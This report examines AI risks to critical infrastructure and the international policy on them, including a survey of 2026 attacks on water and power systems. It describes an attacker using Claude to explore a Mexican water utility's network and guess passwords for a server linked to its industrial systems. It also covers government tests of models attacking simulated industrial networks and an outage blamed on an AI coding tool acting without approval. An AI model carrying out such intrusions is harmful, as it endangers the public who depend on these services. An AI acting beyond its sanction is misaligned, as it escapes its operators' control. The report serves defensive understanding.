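# International cooperation on AI and critical infrastructure: safety, deployment abroad and development

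## Why do AI risks to power, water and communications need international cooperation?

Governments cooperate, often with companies, to keep artificial intelligence from disrupting essential services and to use it to protect them. This cooperation ranges from shared technical advice and joint tests of AI models to treaties, warning networks and agreements on who may buy or use advanced systems. In an early US programme, a presidential order of October 2023 combined several of these activities, but a new president revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

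Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, communications, health and finance. The US legal definition, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) traces to an act of 2001, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would badly damage security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy recognises 16 sectors, including dams, nuclear reactors, banks and farms, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The legal definition is based on damage to the United States, even if the fault began in another country.

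### Inside a water plant

A water plant might draw water from a river, clean it, add chlorine and pump it to a town. Its office computers, which hold customers' bills, staff email and maintenance records, are information technology (IT). The computers and devices that run the physical process are operational technology (OT). A widely used OT device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. One PLC continuously reads a chlorine sensor, compares the reading with the target an operator has set, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump.

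If a water utility's information technology (IT) fails, the utility loses money and perhaps its customers' data, but a failure of its operational technology (OT), which runs the pumps, may leave the town with unsafe water or none. Staff can take a billing server offline to install a security fix, but the pumps have to keep running. Utilities also often keep controllers for decades, so old flaws remain in use. Many plants have linked their IT and OT so that managers can watch the flow from their desks or suppliers can service equipment remotely, and an intruder can use the same link.

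AI can enter on either side. According to DHS figures that GAO reports, federal agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI across the sectors, including forecasting, spotting unusual events and planning new systems. Most sectors had so far added AI to functions they had already partly automated. At the water plant, a model might forecast tomorrow's demand or recommend a chlorine dose. It matters a great deal whether that recommendation goes to a person or straight to the PLC.

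### Three kinds of risk

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued voluntary AI safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. DHS groups the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. It calls on operators to assess and monitor AI risks with repeatable methods and measurable metrics, SecurityWeek reported.

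A criminal could use AI to write a convincing email in the name of a plant's pump supplier and trick an operator into giving up a password. The criminal could also use AI to search the software in the plant's controllers for flaws, or to plan a physical attack on the site. One contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a 2026 collection of expert comments, argued that advanced models expose weaknesses faster than governments and operators can respond.

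An intruder can attack a water plant's AI model rather than its pumps. By feeding the model false sensor readings or tampering with its training data, the intruder can make it recommend a harmful chemical dose while every machine in the plant appears to work normally.

Failures of design or use can happen without an attack. Suppose a developer trained the dosing model on ten years of data from ordinary river conditions. A flood then fills the river with mud and sewage, the model recommends too little chlorine, and an operator who has learned to trust it approves the dose.

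Sorting the risks by cause is useful because different causes need different remedies. Police and intelligence services can share what they know about a criminal group, but they can do little about a badly trained model. That problem calls for better testing and for promptly notifying everyone else who bought the model.

When DHS wrote its guidelines, nobody had established how large these risks were. The October 2023 order had given the agencies responsible for each sector 90 days to assess them, and GAO later reviewed the 17 resulting assessments. All of them identified uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely any harm was, and none combined likelihood with severity to give a level of risk. Ten did not connect their proposed safeguards to particular risks. The agencies blamed the short deadline, a lack of data and gaps in the DHS template, and DHS promised better guidance by the end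 of March 2025. The case for cooperation at that point therefore rested on what could go wrong and how far it could spread, without measurements of how often it happens.

### How harm crosses borders

These risks most commonly cross borders through shared equipment. A handful of firms, including Siemens of Germany, Schneider Electric of France and Rockwell Automation of the United States, sell programmable logic controllers (PLCs) worldwide. If an attacker uses AI to find a flaw in one model, the same method may work against every plant that uses it. A government can warn its own utilities, but it cannot order a foreign manufacturer to write a fix, and it may learn of the flaw only after a utility in another country has been harmed.

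Neighbouring countries trade electricity over shared lines, so a power failure in one can spread to another. When one part of a linked grid fails, the load shifts to the rest within seconds. On 14 August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room. Operators did not see that their lines were failing, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No AI was involved, but an AI system that misread the state of a grid could mislead its operators in much the same way, and neighbouring countries would have no say in whether the utility installed it.

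Communications depend on seabed cables, which carry nearly all data between continents. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable, and repairs took about five weeks. If an operator uses an AI model running in a foreign data centre, a broken cable can cut off the model as well as telephone calls, perhaps during the emergency for which the operator bought it.

Finally, a few American companies supply well over half of the world's cloud computing, and few companies build the strongest AI models. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia stopped customers of British banks from reaching their accounts. Similarly, if utilities in thirty countries used the same AI model, a faulty update could reach them all on the same day, and each might at first mistake the resulting errors for a local problem.

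Local defences do not fix a foreign supplier's product or stop an attacker who works from abroad, and few countries could afford to replace imported equipment, cloud services and models with their own. Still, much of the best protection is local. A plant whose staff can dose chlorine and run the pumps by hand will survive most of these events whatever foreign governments do. Cooperation also carries a risk, because a government that tells others about a flaw in its controllers also tells them how to attack those controllers. In practice, governments usually have to decide how much to share and with whom.

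### Forms of cooperation

Bilateral cooperation is between two governments. Two neighbours that share a power line might agree, for instance, on who calls whom when it fails. Multilateral cooperation involves three or more governments. The Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published advice on AI security, which DHS later built on in its own guidelines, according to *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In multistakeholder forums, companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. Technical standards usually come from bodies where engineers from private firms do much of the drafting.

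These forms of cooperation also differ in whether their rules are binding or voluntary. A state that ratifies a treaty takes on legal duties. Signing is a weaker step. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024, but a signature alone does not put a treaty into force for the signing country. Voluntary texts include joint technical guidance and most UN General Assembly resolutions. One such resolution, which the United States sponsored in 2024, attracted more than 100 co-sponsors, including China, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). A binding text on AI would probably not have gained the same support so quickly. Nobody can enforce a voluntary promise, although a voluntary standard may gain legal force later if a law or a purchasing contract requires it.

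### Section 11 of Executive Order 14110

Section 11 of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, combined four areas of international work into one programme (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The State Department was to lead engagement with allies in bilateral, multilateral and multistakeholder forums, except on military and intelligence matters. It was to encourage them to back voluntary commitments like those American AI companies had already made, and to develop common principles of regulation. The Commerce Department was to work with allies and standards bodies on shared terms, data practices, ways of verifying AI systems, and risk management. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) were to publish guidance on the safe and rights-respecting use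 of AI abroad. DHS was to lead efforts with allies to "prevent, respond to, and recover from potential critical infrastructure disruptions", whether these resulted from AI that operators had built into their own systems or from malicious use of AI.

There was a sensible logic in joining these. Common standards would give countries a shared way to describe and test a system, the development guidance would reach countries that mostly buy AI from others, and the DHS work would carry safety advice to the people who run the plants. The State Department had the job of coordinating the other strands. (The order lists a subsection (e) among them, which section 11 does not contain, presumably a leftover from drafting.)

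The specific tasks were narrower than the duty, though, and mostly concerned prevention. DHS had to plan how to encourage other countries to adopt its guidelines for operators, and then report to the president on cross-border risks to American infrastructure. Section 11 set no deadline for a joint exercise, a common warning system or a plan for helping an ally to restore service. The president can use an executive order to direct only the US government, so any action by other countries depended on persuasion.

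| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce: plan for global engagement on AI standards | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Published on 26 July 2024 |
| Commerce: report to the president on standards work | 180 days after the plan | Fell due after the revocation |
| State and USAID: AI in Global Development Playbook | 365 days (29 October 2024) | Published |
| State and USAID: Global AI Research Agenda | 365 days (29 October 2024) | Published |
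| DHS: plan for multilateral engagement on its guidelines | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Reported complete; no public text has come to light |
| DHS: report to the president on cross-border risks | 180 days after the plan | Fell due after the revocation; no public text has come to light |

The public record is good except on infrastructure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, issued the standards plan on the day it was due, as *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* by Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues (2024). That day the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) declared every 270-day task complete and described the standards plan, but did not mention an infrastructure plan from the Department of Homeland Security. The administration's anniversary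 summary of 30 October 2024 said that "comprehensive plans" now existed for both standards and critical infrastructure, with reports on each to follow in 90 days.

The DHS plan probably existed, but outsiders had reason to want more than an announcement. In *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, researchers at Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counted 150 separate requirements in the order and checked the government's claims against public evidence. They could confirm 49 of the 69 tasks due within 180 days that the White House called complete. Some of the others may have produced documents that agencies did not publish.

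In November 2024, DHS published further domestic advice in a framework that proposed voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The framework also encouraged continued work with international partners, according to Healthcare IT News' *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere*.

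### Revocation and what survived

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revoking order rescinded more than seventy actions in all and told White House officials to review what agencies had done under them (Federal Register, 2025). If DHS finished its plan on the July deadline, its report on cross-border risks was due on 22 January, two days after the order requiring it was revoked. The second round of sector risk assessments was due at the end of that month.

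Three days after the revocation, a further order required agencies to identify actions under the old order that conflicted with a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance", and to suspend, revise or rescind them as appropriate. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a copy of the relevant part of the US Code with its notes, reproduces the text. The order left room for some documents to survive, and NIST reissued the standards plan in April 2025 as *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* by Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025), with only minor editorial changes. Standards work was perhaps the easiest to keep, because it suited the new administration's preference for letting companies lead. In a later presentation, NIST (2026) still promoted a voluntary, market-driven approach to international standards.

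In July 2025, a new order shifted the aim abroad from safe deployment to exports by setting up a programme to promote sales of American AI to other countries. An order of 2 June 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), returned to protecting infrastructure. It directs DHS to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for cyber defence, and it creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Foreign utilities run much of the same software, but the order has no clause on working with allied governments.

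## What harm has AI done to critical infrastructure so far?

No public evidence up to December 2026 shows that AI by itself has cut off anyone's power or water. Attackers have used AI to search a Mexican water utility's network, to write tools for attacking industrial controllers in the United States, and to automate intrusions in several infrastructure sectors. But the worst disruptions of 2026 came from attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that operators had left open to the internet, and nobody has established that AI played a part in those attacks.

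In the table, "shown" means that investigators examined the AI-made tools, and "officially stated" means that government agencies reported that AI was used but didn't publish their evidence.

| Case | Date | AI's part | Effect on services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | January 2026 | Shown | None; the attempt on the industrial systems failed |
| Iranian-affiliated PLC campaign, United States | From March 2026 | None reported | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases |
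| Attacks on water utilities and other sites in many countries | July 2026 | Suspected | Lost remote control, boil-water notices, altered machine settings |
| Small power plant, Britain | July 2026 | None reported | Four-day shutdown |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, United States | August 2026 | Officially stated | None reported |
| Automated intrusions in several sectors worldwide | From October 2026 | Officially stated | None reported |

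### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented case began as data theft. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole vast amounts of official data and civilian records. In late February, the firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the operation. It asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to study the part about a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

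The attacker split the work between two commercial products. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the offices and the industrial systems, identified it and rated it a valuable target. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had entered the operational technology (OT).

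This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the attacker's own files rather than guesses about who or what wrote the code, and it allows a rough measure of what AI contributed. Claude wrote the 17,000-line main attack program and kept repairing it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of tool-making to hours. The methods were old and publicly documented, and Dragos concluded that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems).

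Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice that passwords and firewalls are no longer enough deserves a little caution. Its finding that AI brought nothing new is easier to believe, since a more alarming finding would presumably help it sell more monitoring. A password was enough protection in this case, but many plants still use default passwords, and Dragos warned that AI lets attackers exploit such weaknesses quickly.

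### AI-written tools and automated intrusions

In August 2026 five US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, advisory AA26-231A, 2026). The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring software and let an attacker read or change a controller's memory and program. The agencies said the most targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food.

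The agencies called this "an active threat", but reported no outage and named no culprit. They assessed that the attackers were probably scouting sites and practising so they could cause disruption later. The scripts relied on known flaws, weak passwords and public code. The agencies thought AI had changed the threat by "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make working tools. The technical section does not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They may have had intelligence they could not publish, but outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

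AI-written attack code can also be useless. In April the security firm Darktrace described malware meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants, and press reports treated it as a serious danger. Analysts at Dragos had examined the same sample in March, and in *ZionSiphon* they called it a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model. The code was broken, showed little or no knowledge of desalination, and would not have done significant harm.

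On 5 December the FBI reported more capable attacks in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explained that a Trump administration order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. Since at least October, attackers had been running largely automated campaigns against organisations in several infrastructure sectors around the world. Some used ARTEX, a framework for automated penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The software scouts a network, changes its approach within moments when a request fails, and uses any passwords it finds.

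Earlier that week, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at infrastructure organisations, Skinner reported. Neither agency named a victim in its warning. The FBI also described data theft but no disrupted operations, so these campaigns are better evidence of how attackers now work than of damage to essential services.

### Outages in which AI's part is unproven

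On 7 April 2026 the FBI, CISA, the NSA and three other US bodies issued advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. Since at least March, an Iranian-affiliated group had been connecting to programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that water, energy and local government operators had left reachable from the internet. The group used the manufacturer's own configuration software, copied the controllers' program files, and falsified the readings on operators' screens. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money. The agencies thought the campaign had escalated in response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

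Their account of the group's methods does not mention AI, and it is not clear that the attackers needed it. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, CyberAv3ngers, had compromised at least 75 devices. The group then spent 18 months building tools for several makes of controller, according to research by the security team Unit 42, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). It never had to use a previously unknown flaw, because the controllers were open to the internet.

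The agencies first named Rockwell Automation's controllers as the target. On 22 July they added models from Schneider Electric and Siemens, according to *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory* (2026) by WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for the water sector. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents from 27 July onwards, according to a joint notice by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and some of the attacks degraded water operations. CISA counted more than 100 targeted water systems in July. Attackers changed passwords, some plants switched to manual operation, and there were boil-water notices, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

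The July attacks did wider damage than officials had first acknowledged. In December, NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reported that Dragos had traced the attacks to thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries, in oil and gas and manufacturing as well as water. In the first wave, attackers locked operators out, which is hard to miss. A second wave went largely unnoticed because attackers altered machine settings, which operators would notice only if they remembered the earlier settings. NPR found no evidence, though, that the attacks on utilities had made the water dangerous.

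Dragos reportedly thinks that AI probably helped to write the malware in the second wave, but this claim is third-hand. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026) relayed it from another outlet, Startup Fortune, which gave no further detail. The Monitum OT item also ties the malware to Iran, although NPR reported that Dragos does not link the group behind it to any particular state. Dragos told NPR that the malware was unsophisticated and that the attackers had little understanding of the processes they were disturbing. Beginners might produce such malware with or without an AI model.

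A second possible connection involves the Siemens controllers in the August warning. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* reported that the device the AI-written scripts targeted had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. But the FBI and EPA had seen the attacks that began on 27 July only on Rockwell controllers. The same people may have been behind the scripts and the attacks, since the Iranian-affiliated group had targeted both makes, but no agency has publicly connected the scripts to an outage.

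It is also unclear who carried out the July attacks. The US government had not accused anyone by early December. Most experts suspect Iran, and Musheno (2026) attributed the attacks to Iran outright in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS.

Even less is public about the attack on the British power plant. On 22 August the *Telegraph* reported that Iran-linked hackers had shut it down for four days in July, and nearly everything known about the attack comes from that report, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*. The British government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said there had never been a risk to the wider system, according to The Irish Times' *Iran linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The National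 Cyber Security Centre, the agency that deals with attacks on infrastructure, had apparently received no outage reports from regulated power stations. Officials nonetheless briefed the heads of energy companies on protecting their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

Robert M. Lee, who runs Dragos, warned against blaming Iran too quickly, because another country could be imitating it. "It's probably Iran. But probably isn't enough in geopolitics," he wrote, according to SecurityWeek. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents, though he did not know what type of plant was involved or which devices the hackers had reached. None of these reports attributes a role to AI, but too little is known about the method for anyone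 outside the investigation to rule it out.

### Accidents with AI that operators installed

Accidents are far less well documented than attacks. There is no known documented case of an AI system that the operator had chosen to install cutting off power or water. The nearest examples are varied and come from health, transport and cloud computing.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a model that hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the university's hospital records, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. The researchers measured the model's accuracy, so the study doesn't show how many people came to harm.

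A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and the blackout produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. The AI helped spread the disruption from the electricity network to the roads, though it did not cause the power cut.

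The same month, an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* later reported that an AI coding tool had made the change that caused the interruption, after engineers let it act without a second person's approval. Amazon blamed the engineers' permissions settings and said the AI's involvement was a coincidence.

That dispute suggests why the record is so thin. When an operator approves a bad recommendation from a model, the incident may well be recorded as "operator error", and the forms often have no place to note that a model was involved. A utility may also have no duty to report a mistake that staff caught in time. Accidents are probably undercounted, though nobody knows by how much, so the short list of known cases is poor evidence that AI in plants is safe.

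### Tests on simulated networks

Governments can test what a model can do before an attack happens. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds imitation computer networks and sets advanced models to attack them. Two of these are "The Last Ones", which represents a company's network, and "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. In the institute's results of 13 May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial attack in about 3 of 10, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*. No model had completed the industrial attack before. In results the institute published in March, the best attempt completed three of the attack's seven steps.

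Ten attempts are enough to prove that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%, and with 6 in 10, from about 31% to 83%. These ranges overlap too much to establish that the industrial network was harder. The results are also from May, so they are best taken as a minimum for what the strongest models could do by December.

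A simulation makes some things easier for the attacker. The institute has acknowledged that its simulated networks lack active defenders and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. At a real utility, someone might notice a flood of failed logins and disconnect the machine. Designers also make sure that a simulation contains a route to the target, whereas the attacker in Monterrey could not get past a password. Even if an attacker took control of a real plant, mechanical safety valves, backup tanks and staff who know how the water should look could prevent harm.

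In other respects, real attacks are easier than the test. The model has to break into the network it is given, but a criminal can try thousands of utilities until he finds one with an open controller. Many of the July victims had no barrier comparable to the simulated one. A low success rate against a well-built network may therefore be a poor measure of the risk to a small town's pumping station.

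Other researchers have worked with actual equipment. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, September 2026) reports on tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs of types that water utilities use. These tests avoid one objection to simulations, that the devices are only imitations, but the PLCs were on a test bench and were not supplying a town.

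### The surge in recorded software flaws

Companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, the technology site Clubic reported in November. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the total number of recorded flaws has doubled and the share exploited has stayed the same, the number exploited has roughly doubled too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400 on these figures. But a flaw is recorded when somebody finds and reports it, usually so that the manufacturer can fix it, and many of the extra flaws were in products all along. More discoveries should eventually make software safer, provided that the fixes reach the people who run it.

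That condition is hard to meet for plants that have to keep running. Finding flaws can also cause disruption before any attack succeeds. In October, several large websites limited access while they fixed newly found flaws in the programming language PHP. However, the totals cover all kinds of software and are very weak evidence about PLCs in particular. The Iranian-affiliated campaign and the Monterrey intrusion would have gone much the same way if nobody had found any new flaws in 2026.

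### Faster attacks or new abilities?

Some people who study these cases think AI mainly speeds up attacks that skilled people could already carry out. Experts told Axios that it reduces the time and knowledge an attacker needs without fundamentally changing how hackers get in. Others think AI is giving attackers new abilities, and they can point to the simulated industrial network and the largely automated campaigns of the autumn.

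We would expect different victims under the two readings. If AI mostly adds speed, the victims should still be those with exposed controllers and poor passwords, but there should be more of them, and more attackers should barely understand what they are attacking. If AI gives attackers new abilities, they should sooner or later break into well-defended plants, perhaps through controller flaws that no human had found.

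The first prediction has been more accurate so far. No publicly documented attack on a plant in 2026 depended on a flaw that AI discovered, and most of the plants that were hit had left their equipment exposed. "Disrupting industrial equipment at scale now depends on exposure, not skill," Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR. But the July attacks only partly support this view, because they might have happened without any AI.

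A good objection is that "new" depends on who is attacking. An experienced industrial hacker would have learned nothing from Claude's work in Monterrey. The actual attacker apparently knew nothing about industrial systems, but within hours of entering the network had a model that could pick out the server that mattered, which was a new ability for that person. Speed matters too. If a utility needs a month to fix a flaw and attackers used to need two months to exploit it, cutting the attackers' time to a day makes a safe plant vulnerable, even though the method is the same.

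The evidence that AI provides abilities nobody had before comes from tests, and the industrial result was only seven months old by December. Attackers are often slow to adopt new tools, and the companies that make the strongest models try to stop criminals from using them. The pattern of 2026 may not last. For now, the most useful defence is the cheap, old-fashioned step of taking controllers off the public internet. US agencies told operators to do this in both the April and August advisories, and it works whether a person or a model wrote the attack.

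## How can an operator put AI into a plant safely?

The safest way to use AI in a plant is to let it advise while people and ordinary automation stay in control. This is the central advice of CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the main joint guidance on AI in the systems that run physical processes. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several technology companies contributed, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell the kind of monitoring the agencies recommend.

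The right precautions depend on where in the plant the AI is used. In a water plant, the chlorine sensor is at the lowest level, and the programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs the dosing pump is just above it. Operators' screens come next, then the site's records, then the office computers. Predictive models, which learn patterns from past readings, mostly work at the lower levels. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text, mostly work in the office on data copied out of the plant. CISA and its partners warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because they can invent plausible but false information.

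### Learn how the model can fail

The agencies' first principle is to understand AI, especially how it can fail. One risk is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data, for example when a town switches from river water to well water.

Another risk is that AI bypasses a safety process. Many plants have a cut-off that stops a pump when a reading passes a fixed limit. If the installer gives the model any control over that cut-off, an intruder might be able to disable it by tampering with the model or its data.

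Staff who have relied on a model for years may also forget how to run the plant without it. CISA advises operators to write down what to do when the model's output is wrong, and to train staff to check that output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. The operator should also settle who is responsible for the system at each stage of its life. Otherwise the model's developer, equipment supplier and installer may each assume that another is maintaining it.

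### Decide whether the plant needs AI

The second principle is to consider the particular use. Before buying anything, an operator should ask whether a tool it already has would do the job. The NSA's summary (2025) advises operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The agencies give a fictional example of a company that wants to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Before buying a system, the company sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that the extra data traffic stay within a fixed share of the network's capacity. Managers can later use targets like these to reject a system that works but brings too little benefit.

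The operator also needs to protect the plant's data. Network diagrams and equipment lists stay useful to an attacker for years, and a foreign supplier may have to hand over data if its own government demands it. CISA recommends that, where possible, the plant push readings out to a separate AI system that has no standing connection back in. An intruder who took over the AI would then have no open route to the pumps.

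Some suppliers now build AI into ordinary equipment, so an operator can acquire a model without having asked for one. The agencies suggest using the contract to find out about it and control it. The main terms to seek are:

- a full account of the product's AI features, its software components and where the model runs
- notice if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
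- limits on where the plant's data goes and whether the supplier may train models on it
- the ability to run on site without a constant internet connection
- the operator's right to switch AI features off

A national power company can probably get most of these terms. A town that buys two controllers from a multinational will usually have to accept the standard contract, unless larger buyers have already persuaded the supplier to change it.

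### Test it and put someone in charge

The third principle covers governance and assurance, meaning who is responsible for the AI and how the operator knows that it works. CISA recommends giving defined roles to senior management, security staff and the engineers who know the plant. The operator should fit AI into its existing security reviews and audits, because a separate process would be easier to neglect.

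An operator should first test an AI model on equipment that serves nobody. Early tests can be crude and quick, but later ones should use real controllers in a realistic set-up before the model goes into the working plant for further trials. The operator also needs to choose a level of performance below which the plant goes back to its non-AI controls.

Standards offer limited help so far. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office systems, and that an AI product may not meet a plant's strict safety certification requirements. They also leave open whether current methods of explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

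### Keep a person and a fallback

The last principle is to build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. An operator should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, record the AI's inputs and outputs, and define safe limits for the equipment. Important actions should have a "human in the loop", a person who must approve them first. If the model only recommends maintenance, the plant can treat its advice like any other proposed change. CISA urges more caution when AI directly adjusts equipment, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

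The plant also needs a way to run without the model, either by hand or with conventional automation, and its emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the model. This may be the hardest advice to follow. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. A plant that already struggles without its ordinary computers should be wary of adding another system it might come to depend on.

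### Illustration: a chlorine alarm that is nearly always wrong

Human approval protects less than it seems to if the person sees too many false alarms. Suppose a model checks a plant's chlorine readings once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. It raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the checks when nothing is wrong. Five faults occur during the year, each lasting one check, and the model detects 90% of them.

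The model then produces about 526 false alarms a year and, on average, 4.5 real ones, so about 0.8% of its alarms are real. The supplier could truthfully advertise the model as 99.9% accurate, but the operator would get about ten false alarms a week and a real one every two or three months, and would probably soon learn to ignore them all.

Confirming each alarm with a second sensor is much more useful than detecting more faults. Even a model that caught every fault would hardly help, because nearly all the alarms would still come from the half-million normal checks. The last row of the table shows the result if the second sensor confirms 1% of false alarms and 90% of the real faults that the model detects.

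| Design | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as described | 526 | 4.5 | 0.8% |
| Model that catches every fault | 526 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Model plus second sensor | 5 | 4 | 44% |

The improvement depends on the sensors failing independently, and two sensors in the same dirty pipe may fail together. In this example, the second sensor also causes the plant to miss one more real fault every couple of years.

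CISA's most relevant advice, under the fourth principle, is to compare false positives with the "base rate of true positives", or how often real faults occur. The first principle covers training staff to check alarms against other sensors, and the second covers setting a tolerable number of false alarms before buying. Testing under the third should reveal the real false-alarm rate if the trial includes plenty of normal days, since a short demonstration full of staged faults would make this model look excellent.

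The same figures show why the agencies are wary of letting AI control equipment directly. If each alarm automatically changed the chlorine dose, the plant would make about 526 needless changes a year.

### From secure development to AI agents

The December principles are part of a series that began in November 2023, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published guidelines for secure AI development. Agencies from 18 countries, including Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, backed them. The guidelines cover four stages of an AI system's life, which are design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The December principles keep these stages but add procurement to the development stage, since an operator may buy its AI from a supplier.

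The joint guides first covered building AI, then using it, and then the data it learns from. The newest, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Date | Joint guidance | Countries | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | 18 | Building AI securely |
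| April 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | Five Eyes | Running AI that someone else built |
| May 2025 | AI Data Security | Five Eyes members | Tampered, unreliable or outdated data |
| December 2025 | Principles for AI in OT | 7 | AI in industrial plants |
| May 2026 | Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Five Eyes | AI agents |

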